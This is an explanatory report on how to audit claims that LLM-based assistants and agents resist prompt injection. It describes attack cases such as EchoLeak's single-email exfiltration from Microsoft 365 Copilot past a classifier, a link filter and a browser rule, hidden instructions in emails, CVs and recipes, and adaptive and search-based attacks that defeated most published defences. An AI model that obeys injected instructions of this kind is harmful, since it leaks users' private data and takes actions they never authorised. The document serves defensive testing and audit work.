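# Auditing the security of LLM-based systems: evidence of resistance to prompt injection

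## Prompt injection, the systems it affects, and what an audit is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker places instructions in text that the software reads, such as an email or a web page, and the software follows them, contrary to what its maker and user intended. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. According to Microsoft (2025), prompt injection with instructions hidden in outside content is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to the company. Prompt injection is also first on the 2025 list of risks to LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

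Nobody has found a way to remove the weakness from the models themselves, but suppliers still sell products as resistant to it. A bank that wants to buy such a product, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs a way to check the claim.

### How an LLM-based system is put together

An LLM takes a stretch of text, computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats. It cannot open a mailbox or send anything without ordinary software around it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides the whole system into the model, the guardrails and design choices that constrain it, the external tools, and the harness, which is the program that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of the work from one step to the next. An agent is a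 system that chooses and carries out actions through its tools.

Take an office assistant that a company gives to its staff. It reads the employee's mailbox, searches company files and can send mail. An employee asks it whether the printer supplier has replied about an invoice, and the following happens:

1. The harness builds a text. At the top stands the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the supplier of the assistant: whom it serves, what tone to take, which files never to send outside. A description of the available tools comes next, then the employee's question.
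2. The model continues this text with a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for "invoice". The harness recognises the format and runs the search.
3. The harness pastes the mails it found underneath everything else and feeds the longer text back to the model.
4. The model continues again, perhaps with another request (search the files for the contract), perhaps with an answer. The loop runs until an answer comes.

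In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and pastes them into the model's input. By the end of the loop, that input contains text from several authors, only some of whom the company chose.

| Text in the assistant's input | Who wrote it | Could an attacker have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The supplier, sometimes the customer too | Not normally |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier or the maker of the tool | Yes, if the tool's maker is dishonest or hacked |
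| The request | The employee | Only if the employee pastes in text from elsewhere |
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address | Yes |
| Company files | Staff, clients, contractors | Yes, where a file came from outside |
| Notes kept from earlier sessions | The assistant | Yes, if they draw on any of the above |

Software companies mark the boundaries between text from different sources. They label the system prompt and the user's turn differently, and many products wrap outside text in delimiters and tell the model not to act on anything inside them. But the labels and the instruction are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, so they only change the probabilities of what the model generates next. The harness has no setting that restricts which tokens the model can act on.

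In a chatbot without tools, the worst result is usually a bad piece of text, but the office assistant can do more harm. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem", because the damage is a leaked record or a money transfer. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a mail agent that receives a stranger's message with hidden instructions to gather sensitive mail and forward it. That attack only works if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send something out. The office assistant does all three, which is also what makes it worth buying. The same model in a product with no mail tool and no files could receive the same message and leak nothing, so a claim of resistance has to be about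 a whole system in a particular configuration.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, defines the two main forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives crafted instructions straight to the system "in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker, with the same aim, "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input".

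In a direct injection, the user tries to make the system break its instructions. For example, an employee might word a request so that the office assistant hands over the salary file, which its system prompt tells it to withhold. An indirect injection can come from a stranger who emails the employee a message containing a hidden line addressed to the assistant. The employee is then the victim, and may well not see the line if it is white text on a white background. Microsoft points out that a plain text file can also contain an indirect injection, as can the data a tool returns.

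One common case does not clearly fit either definition. The employee copies a paragraph from a web page into the request, unaware that it contains instructions. The attacker embedded those instructions in data, which fits the indirect form. But according to a note in the draft standard, the user in the indirect form does not explicitly supply the instructions at the time of interaction, and here the employee pastes them in. Pasted text matters for defences that treat the user's own turn as trustworthy, a simplification that Narisetty and colleagues find throughout the literature. An auditor should ask whether the supplier has counted it as direct or indirect injection.

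Both definitions also depend on the words "intended use". Mail is supposed to influence an assistant that summarises mail, so nobody can say whether a given influence was a successful attack unless the supplier has written down what the assistant is for and what it must never do.

Jailbreaking is a different attack that people often call prompt injection, a confusion Willison (2024) complained about. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. He does not count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined. Someone who coaxes a bare model into giving instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it. The stranger who gets the office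 assistant to forward a contract does not need to jailbreak the model, because forwarding a contract is an innocent act that no safety filter would block, and it is wrong here only because of who asked for it.

Sources do not draw this distinction consistently. In *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, an article on Microsoft's news site, Ho calls all direct attacks jailbreaks. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection, and that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" on product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. A supplier could therefore report a good prompt injection score from a large set of jailbreak attempts without having tested the system against hostile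 email.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into an SQL query, a visitor can type SQL into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and get the database to execute it.

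The parameterised query prevents this attack. The developer sends the database a query with a gap where the surname belongs. The database's parser, which works out the query's grammatical structure, fixes that structure before the visitor's text goes into the gap. If the visitor types a command, the database treats it as a surname to search for and does not execute it. Because this protection does not depend on recognising hostile input, it also holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

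LLMs have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar: SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no grammar that does this, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A parser for English would probably have nothing to look for, because the same words can be information, a task or an attack. "Please send the signed contract to Maria by Friday" is information if the employee asked for a summary of the mail, a task if she asked the assistant to deal with her manager's requests and the manager wrote it, and an attack if it came from a stranger called Maria.

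David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the centre in December 2025. He considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison leads experienced engineers to expect an equally good fix. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to put the developer's instructions first, marking outside text as data and scanning it for attacks all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. He prefers to describe the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects only to reduce the likelihood and impact of such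 attacks on an LLM, and he advises being wary of any product that claims to stop them.

This judgement applies to current models, and David C hedges it, writing that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Experimental work cited by Narisetty and colleagues supports it. Zverev and others found that current models do not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one. Defences inside the model are still useful, since some hold known attacks to low success rates, but they lack the guarantee that a parser gives. That guarantee has to come from the software around the model, through designs that keep instructions and data apart before an action takes effect.

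### EchoLeak

Similar office assistants are in daily use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the other Office programs, and can read a user's mail and any files that user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider use a single email to make Copilot pick out confidential material and send it to a server the outsider controlled. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack took effect when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and the system retrieved the hostile email along with everything else. It could expose anything Copilot had access to for that user, including emails, spreadsheets and chats.

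Microsoft had protected Copilot against this with a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where an answer could load content from. The researchers got past all of them. One expects a classifier to fail occasionally. The filter and the browser rule, however, were conventional code, and they failed because they did not cover every case. That is a more ordinary kind of mistake, and a careful reader of the design might have caught it.

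Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss put the total repair time at five months, which is long for a flaw of this kind, partly because the problem was new and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral also write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's sources in some contexts. Such measures close routes by which data can leave or hostile text can enter, but they do not give the model a way to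 distinguish instructions from other text.

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The copy of the entry at GCVE (2025) records two severity scores on the same ten-point scale: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the American National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw reached beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected the integrity of data, while the database rates it as doing neither.

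The entry lists no exploitation, and Microsoft said no customer suffered harm. Outsiders can do little to confirm such a statement about a hosted product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in a ChatGPT research agent with access to Gmail. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing.

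### What an audit is, and what it can rest on

Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, but an auditor can work by agreement with the supplier and ask to see the design. An audit also produces a finding against stated criteria, whereas Aim's work uncovered a flaw. People use "audit" for almost any inspection, so it helps to distinguish four terms.

An evaluation measures some property of a system, for example by sending the office assistant 500 hostile emails and counting how many cause a file to leave the company. It needs no pass mark. An audit is a systematic, documented examination that compares evidence with criteria fixed in advance and reports how far the system, or the organisation behind it, meets them. The auditor may run evaluations or rely on somebody else's. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process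 or organisation meets a published set of requirements. A certificate for the supplier's management procedures does not cover the assistant itself. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law and the product, the provider may be allowed to do this alone.

Who does the assessment matters as much as what it is called. A first-party assessor is the supplier itself, for example its internal team of attackers. That team knows the system best and has the most to lose from a bad result. A second-party assessor has an interest in the product as a user. For example, the bank that intends to buy the office assistant may send its own security staff or hire a firm. A third-party assessor belongs to neither the supplier nor the user.

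The evidence itself comes in three kinds, and the office assistant can show what each looks like.

Test evidence consists of results from running the system, including under attack: of those 500 hostile mails, three got a file out.

Architectural evidence shows that the system's structure, enforced outside the model, makes a stated bad outcome impossible or limits it. For example, the mail tool's code might refuse every recipient outside the company, whatever address the model supplies. An auditor can read that code, check that no other route leads out, and conclude that no mail from a stranger can cause the assistant to send a file to an outside address. Microsoft similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. EchoLeak shows why the auditor must check for other routes, since Copilot's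 browser rule was deterministic and still left one open.

Process evidence shows that an organisation follows its stated procedures. For the office assistant, it might be a risk assessment dated before the supplier switched on the mail tool, or a log of how quickly the supplier dealt with reported flaws. Such a log would include the five months Microsoft took to deal with EchoLeak. That entry shows how the company handles a new kind of report, but not whether the next hostile mail will work.

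## What it can mean for a system to resist prompt injection

A supplier who advertises the office assistant as "resistant to prompt injection" could be making any of four claims:

1. A tendency claim: the model usually ignores instructions in the mail and documents it reads.
2. A rate claim: a specified attacker who makes k attempts succeeds with a probability of at most p.
3. A non-interference claim: untrusted content (any text an attacker could have written) cannot cause a specified action or disclosure.
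4. A containment claim: an injection may succeed, but the harm stays below a stated limit.

Different evidence refutes each claim. If one hostile email gets the assistant to send a file to a stranger, that disproves a non-interference claim about outgoing mail but hardly weakens the tendency claim. A containment claim can be true even if the model follows every injected instruction. If non-interference holds for outgoing mail, the success rate of attacks through outgoing mail is zero, but an attack that makes the assistant delete the calendar may still succeed.

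### Tendencies and rates

Developers train models to resist prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) describes how developers put untrusted data in a separate message type and train the model on simulated injections, so that it learns to follow only the trusted prompt. An attack counts as successful if the model completes the injected task.

"Usually" can be true only of a particular set of cases, and an attacker does not draw emails at random from the supplier's test set. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows the consequence for spotlighting, the marking of outside text as data. In the paper's mathematical model, the attacker may choose how the LLM reads any text, and data then leaks whatever marking the harness uses. The proof of security depends on assuming that the LLM treats marked text as data, which is what the supplier was supposed to show.

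It is also unclear which instructions the model should ignore. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) splits the input into a trusted task and untrusted content. The content can supply information and guidance but cannot authorise a departure from the task. Under this rule, the model should ignore an email's demand for the salary file. The rule helps less with injections close to the user's own task, which are the paper's subject. If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's offer, and the offer contains the line "list delivery times first", the assistant can reasonably comply. The line "leave out the cancellation fee" has the same form, but following it would mislead the employee.

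A rate claim is more exact:

Pr(at least one success in k attempts) ≤ p

The supplier also has to specify everything else in the sentence: who the attacker is, what counts as an attempt and as a success, which tasks the figure covers, and which version of the system. The number of attempts strongly affects the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attack success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. So nobody can calculate the rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one, and the supplier has to measure the rate at the k it advertises.

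Resistance also depends on what the attacker knows. The attacker in *SecPO* knows the user's prompt, the harmless data and the format in which the harness presents them to the model, but cannot change any of these. Someone who copies attacks from a public list is much weaker. Because p is an average, a rate of 1% could mean that every task fails 1% of the time, or that a few tasks always fail and the rest never do. TheDifference matters to a bank if one of the tasks that always fail is making payments.

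### Non-interference

Non-interference is an idea from the computer security of the early 1980s. Let t be everything that reaches the system from trusted sources during a run, such as the system prompt and the employee's request. Let u be all the untrusted content, and P(t, u) the list of protected actions that the system takes, with their arguments. The system has the property if, for every t and for any two u and u′,

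P(t, u) = P(t, u′)

Suppose the protected actions are all messages that the assistant sends outside the company. The employee asks whether the printer supplier has replied about the invoice, once with the ordinary mailbox and once after a stranger has added a page of instructions to it. If the property holds, the assistant sends the same outside mail both times (here, none). This must hold for every other request and every other mailbox. Test runs cannot cover them all, so support for the claim has to come from the system's structure.

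An LLM picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ without any attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore requires that changing the untrusted input not change the probability of any protected result. As is standard in this field, it still allows untrusted input to affect whether the program finishes. This exception leaks little in a single run, but the paper identifies a retry loop in CaMeL, a well-known design that derives an agent's tool calls from the user's request. An attacker could use the loop to repeat the leak and extract a whole secret bit by bit.

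The formula has a counterpart for disclosures. If the secret changes while the attacker's mail stays fixed, what the attacker receives must stay the same. An auditor needs both formulas, because an assistant that mails the company's account number to the same outsider every morning, whatever is in the mailbox, satisfies the first but fails the second.

Strict non-interference rules out many of the tasks people buy an assistant to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer solve it whatever the data contain. If every action and answer is protected and all the data are untrusted, the assistant can do only data-independent tasks. Completing today's items on an employee's to-do list is not data-independent, because the right actions depend on the list. If outsiders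 can add items to the list, the assistant cannot do this task under the strict rule.

Researchers have proposed several weaker forms. The simplest lets untrusted content fill in some arguments of an action but not choose the action or its recipient. In the formula, P keeps only the name of the tool and the recipient, while the amount or the text of the message may vary. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) also restricts what can fill the open arguments. A second model reads the web page and may return only a value of a requested type, such as a date or an email address, or one of several alternatives that the planning component wrote beforehand. The attacker should be able to make a check fail but never to pass a value they chose. Asking another LLM whether a software package is the right one does not meet this standard, because the attacker can put a plea to the LLM in the package's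 name. Restricting the type is not enough for a recipient either, which has to come from a list because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

A second weakening lets the user authorise exceptions. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, bars untrusted content from driving a sensitive action unless the user has authorised the exact value involved. Approval that doesn't specify the value can be misused. In one of Dongol's examples, a user called Alice approves each use of the mail tool, and an injected instruction uses her approval to send private data before her own reply goes out. If she approves the exact text instead, someone who reads the outgoing messages learns nothing extra, but someone who can also time them may still learn whether the private data matched her reply.

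Dongol proposes comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same controls but never follows an injected instruction. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can tell two secrets apart through it only when they could also do so through the imaginary one. Suppose Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email that orders "send your calendar" succeeds, the agent still passes the test, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the email also obtains a password reset code, the agent fails. The advantage of this definition is that nobody has to write a list of permitted disclosures for each task.

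As Dongol points out, the comparison can allow an injection to leak more than the agent normally would. For example, an agent might tell outsiders whether their guess at a secret number is right. If an injection makes it send the whole number, the agent still meets the criterion, because for any two numbers some guess would have told them apart without the injection. Dongol gives a stricter variant that excludes this. The criterion also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that deletes the calendar.

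Each of these relaxations may let an attacker regain influence, so an auditor has to be able to find them. Garby and colleagues criticise an option in Costa and colleagues' system that lets small values such as yes or no pass a check, because on a given run nobody can tell an intended exception from a leak. In Garby and colleagues' own language, a programmer has to write every such exception into the program as an explicit command.

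### Containment

A containment claim is true if, whatever actions the model requests, the harm from those that the surrounding controls let through does not exceed a bound B. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent emits. Its design places the limits in a policy gate, a separate executor and an operating-system sandbox, and keeps the gate and its policy out of the agent's reach. In Jing's benchmark, 7.7% of attacks still took effect, compared with 98.3% without controls, so putting the limits outside the model does not by itself make a containment claim true.

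The bound also needs the right unit. A ceiling of €500 per payment limits very little if the assistant can make a hundred payments a day. Limiting the number of messages does not limit what they contain. In another of Dongol's examples, the controls allow one outgoing message per run, and the injection makes the assistant send the reset code in that message.

### Five hard cases

The table shows which claims still hold when the attack or the task differs from the simple case of a malicious instruction in an email.

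| Case | Tendency | Rate | Non-interference | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document falsifies its own summary | Only against explicit instructions | Yes, if testers grade the summaries | No | Only for the assistant's own actions |
| The employee pastes in an attacker's text | Doubtful, since the text arrives as a request | Yes, if the tests include pasting | Only if the system treats pasted text as untrusted | Yes |
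| An invoice sets the amount to pay | No, the assistant has to follow the invoice in part | Yes, once the supplier defines success | In the weaker form, with the payee fixed | Yes, up to the ceiling |
| A tool has a hostile description | Doubtful, since developers often treat descriptions as trusted | Yes, if the tests include such tools | Only if descriptions count as untrusted | Yes, unless the tool's own code is hostile too |
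| An instruction sits in memory for a week | Doubtful | Yes, if the tests run across sessions | Only if stored notes keep their labels | Yes, if the limits also hold over weeks |

The falsified summary is the most serious problem for the non-interference claim. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which an employer asks an LLM for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the CV contains a hidden instruction. The candidate gets extra attention even though the system makes no forbidden tool call. Declaring the summary a protected output does not help, because a useful summary has to depend on the CV.

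Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, offer a formula for this kind of harm, which they call a violation of judgment integrity. If q is the user's query, d the document, J(q, d) the agent's verdict and δ an addition to the document that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The added text does not have to be an instruction. For example, a sentence in a scientific paper claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field can sway an agent that reviews the paper. An auditor can test the property with pairs of documents, but someone has to decide what a correct reasoner would answer. The property also does not cover ordinary lies, such as a brochure overstating a printer's speed, because they change what a correct summary would report.

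Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected commands and forbidden data flows, but with no protection of the model's judgment. They give partial credit to filters that try to find and delete injected text, although these filters guarantee nothing. Containment does not help if a manager reads a false summary and hires the wrong person. For harms that come only through the system's text, a buyer can at present ask for little more than a good measured rate of resistance.

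Pasted text defeats non-interference in a different way. If a design trusts the user's messages, as Costa and colleagues' design does, pasting moves the attacker's words from the untrusted input u to the trusted input t, and the formula restricts only the effect of u. The guarantee still holds formally, but it gives no protection against the pasted text. A supplier could restore that protection by having the interface label pasted passages as untrusted, though this would not cover text that the employee retypes.

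The invoice case is difficult because the stranger's text is supposed to have an effect. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case, a cooking assistant, in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. If the user tells the assistant to follow a recipe from a website, it should obey the instruction to "bake at 350°F", although an outsider wrote it. In their view, a line in the recipe telling it to pay with the card ending in 9876 is a violation, even though paying serves the user's order, because only the user may choose the card. But their formal definition does not classify that line as a violation. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and they stipulate that this payment does.

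The system's supplier has to state which source may set each argument of an action, because asking only whether the action serves the task is too coarse. For the invoice, the employee's request determines whether a payment is made, the account comes from the company's register of suppliers, and the amount comes from the invoice, up to a ceiling. An inflated invoice can still cost the company money, as it could with a human clerk. The arrangement also fails if the assistant can update the register from an email that announces new bank details.

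Researchers disagree about whether to trust tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues trust them, *PromptArmor* (2025) lists them among the untrusted sources, and Dongol leaves hostile ones out of scope. A supplier who relies on a proof should therefore say which of these assumptions the proof makes. A hostile tool may not need to deceive the model. Qu and colleagues describe an image-generation tool whose hidden code reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server. The model could behave perfectly throughout, and a limit on the mail tool would not stop the theft. Qu and colleagues also report that one campaign planted over 1,000 malicious add-ons in the open collection for OpenClaw, an agent framework.

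Whether a claim of resistance covers a stored instruction depends on where the supplier considers a run to end. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to note that the printer firm's invoices now go to a new address. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to forward an invoice. The input now contains the assistant's own note but no hostile email. Siu and colleagues observe that benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so a low measured attack success rate may not be evidence of resistance to this attack. Dongol's guarantees no longer hold when memory carries over between sessions. The limits in a containment claim can also fail, because a note that persists for a week can use up a daily allowance seven times.

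### What makes a claim auditable

Dongol writes that "a defence is secure only for a stated attacker model," and the hard cases show that other things must be stated too. An auditable claim specifies the attacker, the protected assets, the scope (which inputs, tools and sessions are covered), the threshold and the system version, and is backed by evidence that an outsider can check.

Tools that are safe separately can leak together, so the scope has to cover them in combination. One of Dongol's agents is secure if it can either read the inbox or fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. Sound audits of each feature on its own would have missed this leak.

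Jing's study is a good example of how to record a system's version. Jing computed a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) of the control program and another of its policy file, and stored both where the agent could not alter them, so that anyone can detect a later change.

A claim that a system resists prompt injection should also state what work the system can still do. Dongol notes that controls that refuse every action are trivially secure, and Jing's controls refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

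Suppose the supplier of the office assistant advertises "industry-leading protection against prompt injection". An auditor could not show that this claim is false. An auditable version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

| Element | The claim |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with the model, system prompt, tools and settings listed and hashed |
| Assets | The employee's mailbox, calendar and every file the assistant can open |
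| Attacker | Anyone outside the company who can send mail or share a document, and who knows the design; not an employee, and not the maker of a tool |
| Scope | Mail, shared files, pasted text and notes in memory, across sessions; no third-party tools |
| Threshold for disclosure | None of this content can cause the assistant to send data outside the company, unless the employee has confirmed the exact recipient and text |
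| Threshold for summaries | With ten attempts per document, the attacker falsifies a material point in at most 5% of the test documents |
| Threshold for other harm | Even if the model follows every injected instruction, the assistant sends at most 20 internal messages a day and deletes nothing |
| Usefulness | The assistant completes at least 90% of a published list of ordinary tasks |
| Evidence | The code of the tools and a list of every route out of the system; the test documents and logs; an account on which the auditor can repeat the tests |

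The disclosure threshold is the weaker form of a non-interference claim, and a single unconfirmed message to an outside address would refute it. For the summaries, the strongest available claim is a rate. The stated scope excludes installations with third-party tools, so a bank whose staff install such tools can see that the claim does not cover its system.

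## What attack testing can and cannot show

A single successful attack refutes a non-interference claim, but a test in which every attack fails supports only a claim about how often attacks succeed. The strength of that claim depends on who wrote the attacks, how many they tried and what they counted as a success.

### How a test works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, published a benchmark that researchers still use in 2026. It simulates four settings in which an agent might work: an office with mail, calendar and files, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A test case in the office might run like this:

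1. The testers load the simulated office, which contains harmless invented mails, appointments and files.
2. They pick a user task, such as counting today's appointments, and an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Here the goal might be to mail a security code to an outside address.
3. They put the attack into an injection point, a placeholder where an outsider's text could naturally stand, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with the list of tool calls that solve it, so the testers can choose a place that the agent will actually read.
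4. The agent works on the user task with its tools until it finishes.
5. Ordinary code inspects the office before and after the run. One function checks whether the agent solved the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of an LLM as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool an LLM judge. Their benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency has 20 and 7, and the bank has 16 and 9, for a total of 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 cases.

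The AgentDojo benchmark yields three figures: the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it, the share of cases in which it solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without the other two. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. One travel case required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal data to the attacker. The attack never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, and often the agent did only one of the two. To distinguish resistance from inability, AgentDojo also lets testers give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request and see whether it can complete it.

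Results also vary widely within one benchmark. The same attack on the same model succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. A supplier could raise or lower its overall attack success rate just by changing the mix of tasks.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose that testers make n attempts, that each has the same probability p of success, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all of them do fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. For 300 attempts,

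(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

The bound is always close to 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.01%.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Sending that many emails costs almost nothing. An assistant that resists all 300 attempts in a test could still fail about 1% of the time, and a persistent attacker would then probably defeat it.

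The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, which are never a random sample of what future attackers will write.

### Why repeated attempts do not multiply out

Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 63.0% success rate after a hundred attempts, whereas independent attempts would have reached about 99%. The 63.0% figure comes from a chart in Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the model, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

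It is unclear what these figures measure. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to tests in coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, supports The Decoder's account, because the coding results in it are quite different. They are 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200, with the model in its extended thinking mode. Anthropic charts the Gray Swan benchmark twice in the card, once for indirect injection alone and once with direct injection and jailbreaks added. The chart in the announcement is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either version. So a buyer who reads that an attacker succeeds 63% of the time does not know whether the figure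 includes jailbreaks.

The most likely reason for the gap between 63% and 99% is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success in ten of them and no chance in the other ninety. The average success rate per attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken practically all of the ten weak scenarios and none of the rest, or about 10% of the total. If attempts were independent and every scenario had the average 1% rate, we would expect 63% to be broken. In general, when scenarios differ, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates how many will be broken. But a customer whose own use resembles one of the ten weak scenarios would still face a near-certain break after 100 attempts.

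The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found this pattern when it tested five injection tasks on an AgentDojo agent for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded.

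The five tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The malicious program task had a high success rate, which an average over all five tasks does not show.

### Attackers who adapt

Differences between scenarios make later attempts less productive than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts makes later ones more productive, but a test with a fixed list of attacks does not measure this effect.

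In January 2025, CAISI tested how much designing attacks for a specific model can raise their success rate. The tested agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well against AgentDojo's standard attacks. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the office tasks, then measured success on the office tasks they had held back. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the testers had not used the held-back tasks to write the attacks, the increase cannot come from fitting an attack to one particular task. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, although the testers had not designed them for those settings.

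*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most with reported attack success near zero. The defences included prompts that stress the user's task, extra training against known attacks, and filters for detecting attacks. All twelve work on the model or its input and output text, so the study did not test designs that enforce limits outside the model.

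The attacks run in a loop: propose some candidate texts, score how close each comes to the goal, keep the best, and use them to improve the next round. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help. It needs full access to the model, and the study found it unreliable.
- In the reinforcement learning version, a second LLM writes the attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well.
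- A search attack keeps a population of texts, and an LLM suggests variations on the most successful ones.
- People wrote attacks by hand in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the simplest defences were spotlighting and prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the outside text). AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

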